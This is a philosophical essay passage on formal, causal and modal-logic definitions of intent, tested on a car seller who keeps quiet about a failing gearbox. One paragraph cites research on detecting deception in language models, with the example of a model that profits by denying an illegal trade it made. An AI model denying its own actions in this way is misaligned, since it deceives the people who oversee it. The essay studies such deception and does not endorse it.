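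A sufficiency test also misses reasons that work only in combination. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, but she would keep the money if donating brought only one of these benefits. Suppose each is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3. No benefit is sufficient alone, and none is necessary, because the other two would still be worth 4. Since all three are equal, none is the main reason either. The formal definitions correctly count all three as intended, because Alice would keep the money if any two were guaranteed whether or not she donated, so each belongs to a minimal set.

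The main-motive test gives the most plausible results for the first two sellers, but it works poorly when motives are close in size. A seller who gains 3 from the mistake would intend it if silence saves 2.9 in effort, but not if it saves 3.1. The result also depends on how the motives are grouped. Verstein notes that with three equal motives, none is primary unless some are added together. Ferguson also reports Noa Latham's deeper objection to Herman's view, that it makes no sense to have several motives for an action yet be motivated by only one of them. A seller who wants both to protect the price and to avoid a conversation may well be acting on both.

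Verstein also considers a threshold below which a motive is too small to count. This would clear the shy seller and the lawyer with a gain of 0.01. But a company that says nothing about a fault to a million customers may earn a great deal in total, even if it earns very little from each customer's mistake. Applying the threshold to each mistake separately would excuse the whole policy, so the modeller would first have to decide which gains to combine.

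A degree of intent could avoid a sharp cut-off, but existing measures do not separate the sellers by their motives. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, define an *intention-quotient* to help investigate harm by machines such as self-driving cars. It measures how close an agent's policy comes to making an event as likely as possible:

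intention-quotient = (*p* − *p*min) / (*p*max − *p*min)

*p* is the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and *p*min and *p*max are its lowest and highest probabilities under any available policy. In the car sale, silence makes the buyer's mistake certain and telling the buyer rules it out. Every silent seller therefore scores 1, including one who says nothing only because they are rushing to catch a train. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a later version of the score and warns that a high score at a single point may have other explanations.

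Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest gathering more evidence by averaging the score over similar scenarios. With sellers, this could make the score more misleading. If some scenarios involve buyers whose mistakes would cost the seller money, a calculating seller will speak up in those and score 0. A seller too shy to speak to anyone will score 1 throughout, and so will appear more intent on deceiving buyers than the calculating one.

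Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blame that accounts for the cost of speaking. It is the increase in the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by (*N* − extra cost) / *N*, where the modeller chooses *N* and a larger *N* gives the cost less weight. With *N* = 10, a seller's degree of blame for the mistake is 0.9 if speaking costs 1 and 0.5 if it costs 5. This fits the view that people deserve less blame for avoiding a great sacrifice. But when the cost covers only the effort of speaking, the degree of blame is the same whether the mistake is worth 0, 0.01 or 3 to the seller, so we can't use it to work out why the seller kept quiet.

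A measure of motive would have to take into account what the agent gains from the false belief. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that a language model's preference for a falsehood is evidence of deceit only if the advantage of misleading someone contributes to that preference. For example, a model that made an illegal trade may profit from denying it, but a model that made no such trade gains nothing by falsely admitting to one. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, the profit probably plays a part. The shy seller meets Shkolnikov's condition, but the gain contributes very little, raising the advantage of silence only from 5 to 5.01.

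One could therefore measure intent as the share of a seller's reasons for silence that comes from the buyer's mistake. None of these papers defines such a measure. The first seller would score 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%, and the shy seller 0.01 / 5.01, or about 0.2%. This matches the intuitive difference between them better than any of the yes-or-no tests, but it requires payoffs that can be added together. It also lowers a seller's score whenever the other reasons for silence grow stronger, even if the seller is just as eager for the buyer to stay mistaken.

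## What silence is compared with

Most of the calculations so far compare silence with one alternative, telling the buyer about the gearbox. A real seller has more options, such as withdrawing the car from sale or claiming that the gearbox is fine. Whether the seller intends the buyer's mistake can depend on which of these the modeller puts in the reference set.

### The default and the expected action

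Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a natural *default action* often makes a good reference set. The default is usually doing nothing, or doing what everyone expects. People often compare their choice with it, and checking one alternative takes less computation than checking them all. But the reference set never contains the chosen action. When an agent stays silent and silence is the default, as it usually is, the set needs some other action, because otherwise it would be empty and no outcome could pass the test.

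Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the obvious solution, comparing an action with every other action, can go wrong. In their example, Daniel, a philanthropist, can support 5 schools and 4 clinics through program 1, or 2 schools and 5 clinics through program 2. Each school or clinic adds 1 to his utility, and running either program subtracts 1. His utility is therefore 8 for program 1, 6 for program 2 and 0 for doing nothing.

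Daniel chooses program 1. If someone guaranteed the 5 schools, switching to program 2 would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the schools pass the test alone. The clinics do not pass alone, and the schools and clinics together are not minimal. So Daniel intends to support schools but not clinics, which seems wrong. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the schools alone are worth 5, the clinics alone 4 and both together 9. Only the pair passes, so he intends to support both.

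In other cases, comparing an action only with the default of doing nothing is not enough. The agent with the new shoes values saving George at 9 and saving Tom and Jim at 8.5. Doing nothing would also keep the shoes clean, so compared with doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George. If the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim, the agent also intends to protect the shoes, because saving Tom and Jim would be worth 19 if the shoes were sure to survive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the set to include what society views as the moral choice.

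In the third example, a man is expected to take a job that pays $1,000 and pleases his parents. He instead takes one that pays the same and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with taking the expected job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

### Telling, walking away and lying

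The seller's intentions can exclude the buyer's mistake in the same way that the man's can exclude his wages. Suppose walking away from the sale is worth 0 to the seller and leaves the buyer believing the car is sound. A lie also leaves the buyer mistaken and gets the seller the asking price, but the trouble of lying again reduces the value to the seller by 1. The table shows the results of applying the 2018 definition to each alternative separately, with a variable for the trouble of lying.

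| Alternative to silence | Payoff | Payoff with the belief held at *mistaken* | What the seller intends by silence, which pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling | 7 | 10 | The buyer's mistake, and the purchase at the asking price |
| Walking away | 0 | 0 | The purchase at the asking price |
| Lying | 9 | 9 | Avoiding the trouble of lying |

The seller counts as intending the buyer's mistake only when we compare silence with telling the buyer the truth. The buyer would be just as mistaken if the seller walked away or lied, so the mistake cannot explain why the seller preferred silence to either.

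If the reference set contains all three alternatives, the seller still intends the mistake, because one alternative is enough for an outcome to pass the test. But if the seller finds lying no trouble, the lie yields 10, the same as silence, and because of this tie the seller intends nothing by keeping quiet. It is hard to see why having a second, equally good way to deceive the buyer should clear the seller.

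The option of lying can clear the seller of intent even without such a tie. Suppose the seller who dislikes discussing the gearbox loses 1 unit of utility from any conversation about it, whether truthful or not.

| Held fixed | Payoff from telling | Payoff from lying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9 |
| The buyer stays mistaken | 9 | 9 |
| The seller is spared the conversation | 7 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

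When telling was the only alternative, the mistake and the conversation formed a minimal set, so the seller intended both. When the reference set includes lying, the conversation meets the condition by itself, so the pair is no longer minimal. The seller therefore no longer intends the mistake, although it is still worth 3.

This is the same problem as Daniel's, with lying in place of program 2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solved Daniel's case by comparing his choice only with the default, but the silent seller's choice is already the default. A modeller could instead use separate variables for the effort of telling and the effort of lying, so that the effort of telling and the mistake again form a minimal set. But the modeller would need a reason to separate them beyond wanting this result.

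The 2024 definition has the same difficulties. Ward and colleagues say its reference set covers the relevant choices available to the agent, but they give no rule for deciding which choices are relevant.

### A duty to speak inside the definition

If silence counts as intending the mistake only if the reference set includes disclosure, the verdict depends on what makes disclosure a relevant alternative. Often it is a norm, such as a law that requires sellers to disclose faults or a general expectation that they will. A duty to speak then helps determine what the seller intends, even though the definition is supposed to describe the seller's reasons, not judge them.

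Suppose people in one town expect sellers to disclose faults. In another town, they expect buyers to find faults for themselves, and a scrupulous seller declines to sell. A seller in each town keeps quiet about a failing gearbox. Both have the same beliefs and payoffs, and neither would suffer a penalty or feel guilty. If we take the reference set from local expectations, we compare the first seller with one who discloses the fault, and find that the first seller intends the buyer's mistake. We compare the second with one who declines to sell, and find that the second does not intend it, even though the two sellers have the same aims.

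Comparing silence with a norm can also excuse the more profitable omissions. Suppose cheap and expensive faults are equally common, and a seller never mentions either. Silence always pays 10, while telling pays 9 for a cheap fault and 5 for an expensive one. If the custom is to mention cheap faults and hide expensive ones, following it would pay 9.5 on average. It would pay 10, as much as silence, if the buyer's belief when the fault is cheap were held at what silence produces. By the 2024 definition, the seller then intends the mistakes about cheap faults but not those about expensive faults, even though silence gains 5 over telling for an expensive fault and only 1 for a cheap one. If silence is compared with full disclosure instead, the seller intends both.

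The dependence on norms matters most when people use intent to explain why silence was wrong. Someone might argue that the seller wronged the buyer because the seller intended to keep the buyer mistaken. That argument is circular if the verdict on intent already assumes that the seller should have spoken.

Norms have entered formal theories of causation for a similar reason. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes an assassin who decides not to poison a victim's coffee, while a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The equations for this case have the same form as those for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. Yet most people count the lightning as a cause of the fire but not the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival. The paper concludes that the equations alone cannot determine what caused what, and adds information about what is normal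 or true by default. This is a precedent for using norms in a definition, but it does not remove the circularity.

One could reply that no norm is needed, because any action available to the agent may go into the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame this way, by comparing the agent's action with every alternative. (For praise, they compare it only with the default, so a seller who speaks up earns none where disclosure is standard.) *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* likewise requires only that the agent was free to choose another action. The seller could have told the buyer about the gearbox whatever the local custom was, so telling belongs in the set.

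This reply makes every profitable silence suspect. Suppose a mechanic across the road recognises the car and expects to earn 2 from repairing it if the buyer drives away mistaken. The mechanic could cross the road and warn the buyer, but would then earn nothing. If crossing the road takes no effort, the buyer's mistake is enough on its own to pass the test, so the mechanic intends it. The same would be true of an investor who buys undervalued shares without telling the owner what they are worth. Most people would hesitate to put either of them in the same category as the car seller.

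The reply is easier to accept if we separate intent from wrongdoing, as the law does. Ashton notes that an omission is enough for some crimes, typically when the person had a duty of care towards someone in danger. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* also quotes a test for the tort of deceit that requires both a representation of fact and an intention that the victim act on it. On this approach, the mechanic may intend the buyer's mistake without having a duty to correct it.

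But including every available action brings back the problem that the option of lying clears the seller of intent. It would be better to compare silence with one alternative at a time and report each result, although none of these papers proposes this. The seller stayed silent *rather than telling the truth* in order to keep the buyer mistaken, and stayed silent *rather than lying* in order to avoid trouble. Both statements can be true, and neither depends on what the seller ought to have done. A norm may still determine which comparison matters to a court or a customer, but it no longer changes the result.

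### Comparing silence with what would have happened anyway

Another approach, in Compagno's *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (2024), avoids the reference set. Compagno objects that the 2018 definition assumes agents maximise expected utility, and so explains their actions by what it would have been rational to do. Following the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, Compagno wants to start from observed behaviour, because we can judge whether people chose rationally only after we know their actual reasons. The objection applies to the car sale, where every verdict has relied on payoffs that an outsider cannot see.

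Compagno proposes a *final model*, which is a causal model with one variable marked as the agent's action and at least one of its effects marked as wanted. For example, a fire gives both heat and light, and we can test which one people want by watching when they light fires. If they stop lighting fires in rooms that are already warm but light them as often in bright rooms as in dark ones, they want the heat and not the light.

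This test works poorly for silence. Suppose we watch the car seller deal with buyers who will stay mistaken whatever they hear. The seller earns 10 either way and has no reason to speak, so the seller will probably still say nothing. By the test applied to the fire, the silence would not be for the sake of the mistake. People stop lighting fires in warm rooms because lighting a fire takes effort, but keeping quiet usually takes none. The 2018 definition avoids this problem because an outcome can count as intended even if it makes telling only *as good as* silence. But we need the payoffs that Compagno wants to do without to know that the two are equally good.

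Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, develop the idea into a *structural final model*. It joins two copies of a causal model that share the same background factors. The first copy describes what would have happened without the agent, and the second describes what happened after the agent intervened. Building it takes two steps:

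1. Find the value *y* that the outcome of interest would have had without the agent, and copy the model.
2. In the copy, set the agent's action to *f*(*y*), where *f* is a rule that gives the agent's response to *y*.

In Compagno and Zennaro's main example, the temperature of a room depends on the weather and a heater. Without an agent, the heater is on or off regardless of the weather. An agent who wants a warm room turns the heater on only when the room would otherwise be cold, which creates a link between the heater and the weather. Compagno and Zennaro simulated 10,000 data points with such an agent and found this link, which the original causal model could not explain. They treat such an unexpected link as evidence of an agent.

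The rule *f* need not be the best one for the agent, so the method can describe people who act irrationally. The method assumes that the agent knows the true causal graph, and that the background factors stay roughly the same from when the agent assesses the situation to when it acts.

When the agent does nothing, the two copies are identical. Nobody mentions the gearbox and the buyer stays mistaken, both in the copy without the seller's intervention and in the one where the seller keeps quiet. Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge the more general limit that an agent who sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves no trace in the data. They compare this to the old puzzle of distinguishing a numb arm that falls from an arm that someone lowers at the same speed.

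In effect, a structural final model compares every action with the default of not intervening. For an agent who took the default, this is the only comparison that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rule out. Compagno also cites the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who held that one cannot both let something happen and make it happen on the same occasion. If so, silence that lets a mistake continue isn't an intervention. But Compagno concedes that a final model cannot establish what counts as an action, so researchers have to decide this themselves.

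The method is more useful for a seller who sometimes speaks. Suppose half of a dealer's buyers overestimate their car and half underestimate it, and the dealer corrects only those who underestimate it. The price depends on the buyer's first impression and on whether the dealer speaks, just as the room's temperature depends on the weather and the heater. Records of many sales would show that the dealer speaks only when the price would otherwise be too low. Shyness would not explain this pattern. The dealer's silences follow the same rule as the corrections, like the days when the heater stays off. A dealer who never corrects anyone would leave no such evidence.

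Silence can also count as an intervention if the truth would otherwise have come out. Suppose a dealership's software emails an inspection report to every buyer unless the salesperson blocks it. Blocking the report changes what happens, so the two copies of the model differ. If the salesperson stops blocking reports once a contract has fixed the price, the earlier blocking was probably meant to protect the price.

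Compagno and Zennaro's requirements don't allow a legal duty to disclose faults to be treated in the same way, with disclosure as what would normally have happened. The first copy has to describe a system that runs without the agent. The software sends its reports without the salesperson's help, but a seller's duty to speak has no effect on the buyer until the seller speaks.

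## What is intended: a false belief, ignorance or a decision

A seller accused of wanting the buyer to be mistaken could reply that they needed only a signature. Or they could say that they needed only for the buyer not to know about the gearbox, and that any false belief was incidental.

The seller intends the buyer's decision to pay the asking price, but can also intend the belief that leads to it, just as the coffee robot intends to acquire the beans. The appeal to the signature therefore succeeds only if the model leaves out the belief and draws an arrow straight from the seller's decision to the buyer's. In that model, the seller cannot intend anything about the belief, and a further rule has to connect what the buyer does with what the buyer believes.

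The appeal to ignorance is harder to assess because the calculations so far describe the buyer's state of mind with one variable, either *mistaken* or *corrected*. That variable combines two questions, whether the buyer knows about the fault and whether the buyer positively believes the car is sound.

### Ignorance and false belief as separate variables

A buyer who has never thought about the car's condition is unaware of the fault but has no false belief about it. Another buyer may know about the fault and still believe the car is sound, because a friend wrongly said the grinding is harmless.

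Let *K* record whether the buyer knows about the fault, and *S* whether the buyer believes the car is sound. As before, the buyer starts with this belief and gives it up only if they learn of the fault, so the arrows run *D* → *K* → *S*. The price could depend on either variable. A *haggler* bargains over any fault they know about and otherwise pays the asking price. A *cautious buyer* pays the asking price only if they believe the car is sound.

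| Buyer's state of mind | Payoff with a haggler | Payoff with a cautious buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know, believes the car is sound | 10 | 10 |
| Does not know, is undecided | 10 | 7 |
| Knows, does not believe the car is sound | 7 | 7 |
| Knows, still believes the car is sound | 7 | 10 |

Silence leads to the first row and telling to the third. Now suppose the seller tells, but we hold the buyer's ignorance fixed. The false belief then remains too, and the seller gets 10 from either buyer. If we hold only the belief fixed, the buyer knows about the fault but still thinks the car is sound. The haggler then bargains and the seller gets 7, while the cautious buyer pays the asking price and the seller gets 10.

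With the haggler, the seller therefore intends the ignorance, and the false belief is a side effect. This holds for any choice of numbers, because the graph has no path from that belief to the payoff. With the cautious buyer, the seller intends both the false belief and the ignorance that preserves it.

This separates concealment from deception, even though both buyers end up with the same false belief. If deceivers must intend the false belief they cause, only the seller facing the cautious buyer deceives. The seller facing the haggler aims only to leave him without a true belief. Chisholm and Feehan called this negative deception, but Mahon doubts that it is deception. The distinction may not do much to excuse the haggler's seller, since the haggler overpays by as much as the cautious buyer.

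### Evidence about which one the seller wants

An onlooker cannot tell from one silent sale what the seller wants. Ward and colleagues propose inferring intent by fixing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. Here, the outcome to fix is the buyer's belief that the car is sound.

Suppose a dealers' association pays the seller 1 for disclosing a fault. Telling either buyer is then worth 8, so the seller still says nothing. Now suppose a friend's assurances also guarantee that the buyer will keep believing the car is sound. Telling the cautious buyer is now worth 11, so the seller discloses the fault, but telling the haggler is still worth 8, so the seller stays silent. The test needs the bonus because without it a seller facing the cautious buyer would earn 10 either way and might keep quiet out of habit.

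How a seller treats undecided buyers is further evidence of the seller's intent. An undecided haggler already pays the asking price, but an undecided cautious buyer does not. If a reassuring remark takes effort worth 1 to the seller, reassuring the cautious buyer raises the seller's payoff from 7 to 9. A seller who keeps quiet with confident buyers but reassures undecided ones probably wants them to believe that the car is sound. A lack of reassurance is weaker evidence against that intent, since some sellers will stay silent for profit but won't say anything false. Sales records could show whether undecided buyers pay less, but the seller's intent depends on what the seller thinks they will pay.

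### The bomber who needs people only to seem dead

The appeal to ignorance resembles a well-known objection to the principle of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that this principle sometimes permits people to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, when they may not cause it as a means to that end. In the standard example, a terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. Defenders of the principle hold that only the terror bomber intends the deaths. But according to McMahan, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to *appear* dead for long enough to weaken the enemy's resolve, and so need not intend that they die.

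Whether the counterfactual test supports Bennett depends on the causal graph. Suppose the enemy surrenders because the civilians appear dead, and they appear dead because they are. If the deaths were certain even without the raid, the surrender would follow and the bomber would have no reason to fly. The bomber therefore intends the deaths as a means. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* makes a similar reply to Bennett: something has to produce the convincing scene, and the bomber uses killing rather than, say, holograms or mind-altering drugs. *Plans and their Accomplishment* agrees that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by making them dead, but warns that this answer fails in more sophisticated cases.

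If the raid causes the deaths and the appearance of death separately, perhaps because the enemy judges only by the ruins, the deaths are a side effect.

The seller facing the haggler has a better defence than the terror bomber. The civilians' deaths produce the appearance the bomber needs. The haggler's false belief persists because of the ignorance the seller needs, but it does not produce that ignorance.

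However, this defence assumes that ignorance and false belief are separate outcomes. For a buyer who arrived thinking that the car was sound, staying ignorant of the fault seems almost the same as staying mistaken. Philosophers call this difficulty the *problem of closeness*. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, traces it to the idea that intentions are so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever needs to intend a harm. Defenders of double effect must then specify which things are too close to a harm to count as incidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no clear resolution, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the objection remains unsolved.

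The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's alternative, which does not require the agent to intend the harm itself. Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose *because* they are involved, and whether this contributes to the harm. In the car sale, the sellers facing the haggler and the cautious buyer would plausibly fall into the same category, since both profit by keeping a buyer uninformed and the buyer overpays as a result. The seller with a train to catch would fall into a different one. If Quinn is right, the difference between intending ignorance and intending a false belief matters for classifying deception, but much less for judging whether the seller did wrong.

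### The looped trolley track

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of the looped trolley problem shows how closeness affects a causal model. In the ordinary problem, an agent diverts a trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one man. The agent would have diverted it even if the man were certain to survive, so his death is a side effect. In the looped version, the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The agent intends the death if the model merges it with the hit. If the model keeps them separate, the hit causes both the death and the trolley's stopping, and the death is again a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the merged model appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

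The sale to the haggler has the same structure as the trolley model that separates the hit from the death. The buyer's ignorance corresponds to the hit, the false belief to the death, and the purchase at the asking price to the trolley's stopping. If we merge the ignorance and the false belief into one variable, as in the original car sale, the seller intends the mistake with either buyer. So the earlier result that the calculating seller intends the buyer's mistake shows an intention to preserve a false belief only if the price depends on that belief.

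By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's criterion, the model of a seller who can imagine an ignorant but undecided buyer needs two variables. Most sellers have probably met such buyers. But the criterion makes intent depend on what the seller can imagine. A seller who had never thought about undecided buyers would intend the haggler's false belief, while one who had, with the same payoffs, would not.

A side effect can become intended if the agent also wants it for another reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner change the trolley problem so that the man on the side track plans to blow up ten other people. The agent then intends to kill him as well as to save the five. Suppose a haggler who believes that the car is sound will also recommend the seller to friends, which is worth 1. Silence is now worth 11 and telling 7. Telling would be worth 10 if we held only the purchase fixed, 8 if we held only the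 false belief fixed, and 11 if we held both. Telling matches silence only when both are fixed, so the purchase and the false belief form a minimal set, and the seller now intends the false belief too.

Intuition is an unreliable guide to whether a model should have one variable or two. According to the encyclopedia, Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. For example, someone who diverts a trolley onto a workman may seem to intend the workman's death if the goal is to save a rare wildflower, but not if it is to save five people, even though the death is not a means to either goal. People may likewise favour a single variable because they disapprove of the silent seller.

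### Withholding and half-truth in a modal logic

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) distinguishes ignorance from false belief without a causal model. Its modal logic has basic operators for believing, intending and communicating. A model specifies which possible worlds are compatible with an agent's intentions, and the agent intends whatever is true in all of those worlds. The logic does not derive intentions from payoffs or reasons.

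In this logic, the seller *withholds* the information that the gearbox is failing if the seller:

1. does not communicate it to the buyer;
2. believes it;
3. intends that the buyer not believe it.

The third condition requires the seller to intend that the buyer *not believe that the gearbox is failing*. This is weaker than intending that the buyer *believe that the gearbox is not failing*, because an undecided buyer would satisfy the first intention but not the second. The seller facing the haggler therefore withholds information without intending a false belief. Sakama and colleagues follow Carson in distinguishing withholding information from concealing it, which requires doing something to hide it.

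A *half-truth* is a true statement that the speaker uses to lead someone to a false conclusion. In their example, John tells Mary, whom he wants to marry, that he has a permanent job, but not that the company is almost bankrupt. He hopes she will conclude that his income is stable. A car seller might instead say that the car passed its last inspection, hoping that the buyer will conclude that the gearbox is sound. This is a half-truth if the seller:

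1. communicates the statement about the inspection, believes it, and intends the buyer to believe it;
2. does not believe that the buyer already thinks the gearbox is sound;
3. believes that the buyer takes a passed inspection to imply a sound gearbox;
4. believes that the gearbox is not sound, but does not communicate this;
5. intends the buyer to believe that the gearbox is sound.

In the logic, intending that someone believe a claim includes intending that they not believe its opposite. Anyone who tells a half-truth therefore also withholds information, and anyone who lies withholds the truth that the lie contradicts. But someone can withhold information without intending to create a false belief.

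Unlike these acts, deception has to succeed. Sakama and colleagues sketch a definition of deception by half-truth, which requires that the buyer believe the false conclusion because of the half-truth. For deception by withholding, the buyer must believe, because of the withholding, that the withheld fact is false. The seller has to intend only the buyer's ignorance, so the seller facing the haggler deceives on this definition, even though the false belief is a side effect. This conflicts with the strict reading of the traditional definition, which requires deceivers to intend the false belief.

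Sakama and colleagues also define withholding *with an objective*, in which the seller intends the buyer to believe something as a result of not knowing the fact. This definition fits the car sale poorly because it requires that the seller not already think the buyer has that belief, and the car seller knows the buyer arrived with it. For lies, they justify this condition by arguing that there is no reason to lie to someone who already believes what the liar wants. But the seller still has a reason to stay silent, because speaking would end the belief. The definition would need to distinguish what the buyer believes on arrival from what the buyer believes when he pays, and the logic does not model changes in belief over time.

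They also propose guidelines for dishonest agents, which rank withholding above lying, and half-truths above withholding because half-truths at least communicate something true. If we judge by intent, withholding could instead rank above half-truths, since a half-truth requires an intention to create a false belief and withholding does not.

The logic defines the categories exactly but does not show which one a silent seller belongs in. Its formulas for the two sellers differ only if the modeller has already decided that their intentions differ. The modeller can use the counterfactual test to decide this when the payoffs are known.

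### Outcomes that cannot come apart

That test requires holding either the buyer's ignorance of the fault or the buyer's false belief fixed while the other varies. Suppose instead that a buyer with either one is certain to have the other. Could the seller still intend only one of them?

In Sakama and colleagues' logic, an agent who intends something also intends anything logically equivalent to it. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, reject this principle, even for equivalences that the agent knows. A notion is *hyperintensional* if it can apply to one statement but not to another that is necessarily equivalent. For example, people respond differently to "a 40% chance of success" and "a 60% chance of failure", although the two are necessarily equivalent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

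In one of Khaitovich and Özgün's examples, a customer asks a railway clerk for a ticket for train number (2;13), which the clerk knows leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to hand over a ticket for the train with that number, but does not intend to hand over one for a train leaving at that time or from that platform, because neither detail matters to the task.

Khaitovich and Özgün say that an agent intends an outcome if two conditions hold:

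1. The outcome occurs in every possible world in which the agent's intentions are satisfied.
2. Bringing it about is at least a partial solution to the agent's *decision problem*, meaning the practical question the agent is trying to settle.

Khaitovich and Özgün build on *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, in which Beddor and Goldstein also tie intentions to decision problems but represent each problem as a way of dividing up possible worlds. That approach cannot distinguish two basic statements that are true in exactly the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat decision problems as basic objects and specify which statements help to solve which problems. To prove that equivalent outcomes can differ, they use a model with a single world, in which two statements are both true but only one helps to solve the agent's problem.

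By this logic, a car seller who is working out how to keep the gearbox out of the conversation can intend the buyer's ignorance without intending the false belief. The reverse is possible if the seller is working out how to keep the buyer confident. A seller who is working out how to do both intends both.

Some of Khaitovich and Özgün's other examples support the seller less. In one, a citizen intends to pay taxes but does not intend the monarch to spend them on ceremonies, although the citizen knows that the monarch always does. Khaitovich and Özgün explain this by the citizen's lack of control over the spending. The seller, however, could end the false belief by speaking, and so has to rely on the comparison with the clerk.

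Unlike the clerk, who has nothing to gain from the departure time, a seller may gain from the buyer's confidence. In Khaitovich and Özgün's logic, an agent who intends one thing also intends those of its necessary consequences that are partial solutions to the agent's problem. A seller trying to get the asking price from a cautious buyer therefore can't exclude the false belief from their intentions, because the buyer's confidence is part of the solution.

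The logic does not specify how to find out which problem an agent is solving, and a seller has a motive to describe their own problem narrowly. If buyers can be ignorant of the truth without holding the false belief, the seller's behaviour with these undecided buyers provides a check on that description. If ignorance always comes with the false belief, there are no undecided buyers to observe, and the verdict depends on how the seller or the modeller describes the problem.

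## What the silent agent must know, and when intent amounts to deception

Most of the sellers so far have been sure that the gearbox is failing and that the buyer believes it isn't. Real sellers are often less certain. One may suspect a fault without having checked, and another may not know what the buyer has read about the car. The definitions of intent can handle this uncertainty because they use the agent's own model, which includes what the agent considers possible and how likely the agent thinks each possibility is.

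### Intent in the agent's own model

Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known philosophical example. A man drives to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but in his model the uncle and the pedestrian are two people, so he did not intend to kill anyone with the car.

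Similarly, suppose the seller plans to hide the gearbox fault from a buyer who is coming on Tuesday. On Monday the seller chats about the weather with a stranger, not realising that this is Tuesday's buyer. The seller's silence about the fault on Monday leaves the buyer mistaken, but the seller does not intend it to.

A seller can also intend a false belief that the buyer does not hold. Suppose the buyer restores old cars, has already spotted the fault and will pay the asking price anyway. The seller knows none of this, expects 10 from silence and 7 from telling, and so intends the buyer to stay mistaken. Similarly, according to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, a person can be guilty under English law of attempting a crime that the facts make impossible, such as murdering someone who is already dead.

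The law has not always judged intent from the accused's point of view. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), an English court held that a person intends any foreseeable result that is a natural consequence of the act. By that standard, a dealer who missed a grinding noise that any other dealer would have noticed might count as intending the buyer's mistake. The law soon dropped this standard because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. What other dealers would have noticed still matters as evidence, because it is harder to believe a dealer who denies noticing an obvious fault.

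### Mistakes that are possible but unlikely

To intend an outcome, an agent must foresee it as possible but need not think it likely. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* makes this a requirement and supports it with the legal example of the "cowardly jackal", an assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss. If he hits, he has killed his victim intentionally. If low odds ruled out intent, people could attempt long shots with impunity.

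Suppose a seller knows the gearbox is faulty but thinks four buyers in five have read a review warning of the fault. Those buyers pay the lower price whatever the seller says. The others believe the gearbox is sound and pay the asking price unless the seller tells them about the fault. The seller therefore expects to receive an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6 by staying silent and 7 by disclosing the fault.

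| Settings in which the belief is held as it would be under silence | Average payoff from telling | Result against 7.6 for silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Fails |
| The buyer has read the review | 7 | Fails |
| The buyer is mistaken | 7.6 | Passes |
| Both | 7.6 | Passes, but is not minimal |

The 2024 definition limits interventions to particular settings. Under this definition, the seller intentionally causes the mistake in exactly the settings where the buyer arrives mistaken, though the seller never learns which buyers are mistaken. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition also implies that the seller intends the mistake, but does not tie the intention to those settings.

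The same calculation works for any probability *p* that the buyer is mistaken. Silence is worth 7 + 3*p* and telling is worth 7, so the seller intends the mistake whenever *p* is above zero. The size of *p* matters more for whether the seller stays silent. If telling earns a bonus of 1, it is worth 8, and silence is better only when *p* is more than one third. A seller who thinks one buyer in five is mistaken will then tell the buyer.

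A very small probability creates the same problem for the definitions as a very small gain. Suppose speaking lowers a shy seller's utility by 5, and only one buyer in a thousand is mistaken. The mistake contributes 0.003 to the advantage of silence, yet the definitions still imply that the seller intends it. Ignoring unlikely outcomes would fix this case, but it would also imply that the assassin who is unlikely to succeed does not intend the death.

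A seller may also be unsure whether the gearbox is failing. Suppose the seller puts the chance at one in four, and a mechanic offers a free check whose result would go to both seller and buyer. Without the check, the buyer assumes that the gearbox is sound, and the sale is worth 10. With it, the sale is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 7 = 9.25 on average, so the seller declines. If the buyer were sure to stay mistaken whenever the gearbox was failing, the sale would be worth 10 even with the check. By the 2024 definition, a seller who declines therefore intentionally causes the mistake in the settings where the gearbox is failing, without learning that it is.

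In law this is *wilful blindness*, and courts have sometimes treated it as equivalent to knowledge. The formal definition covers it without a special rule, because the seller's decision to decline the check depends on the settings in which the check would have revealed a fault.

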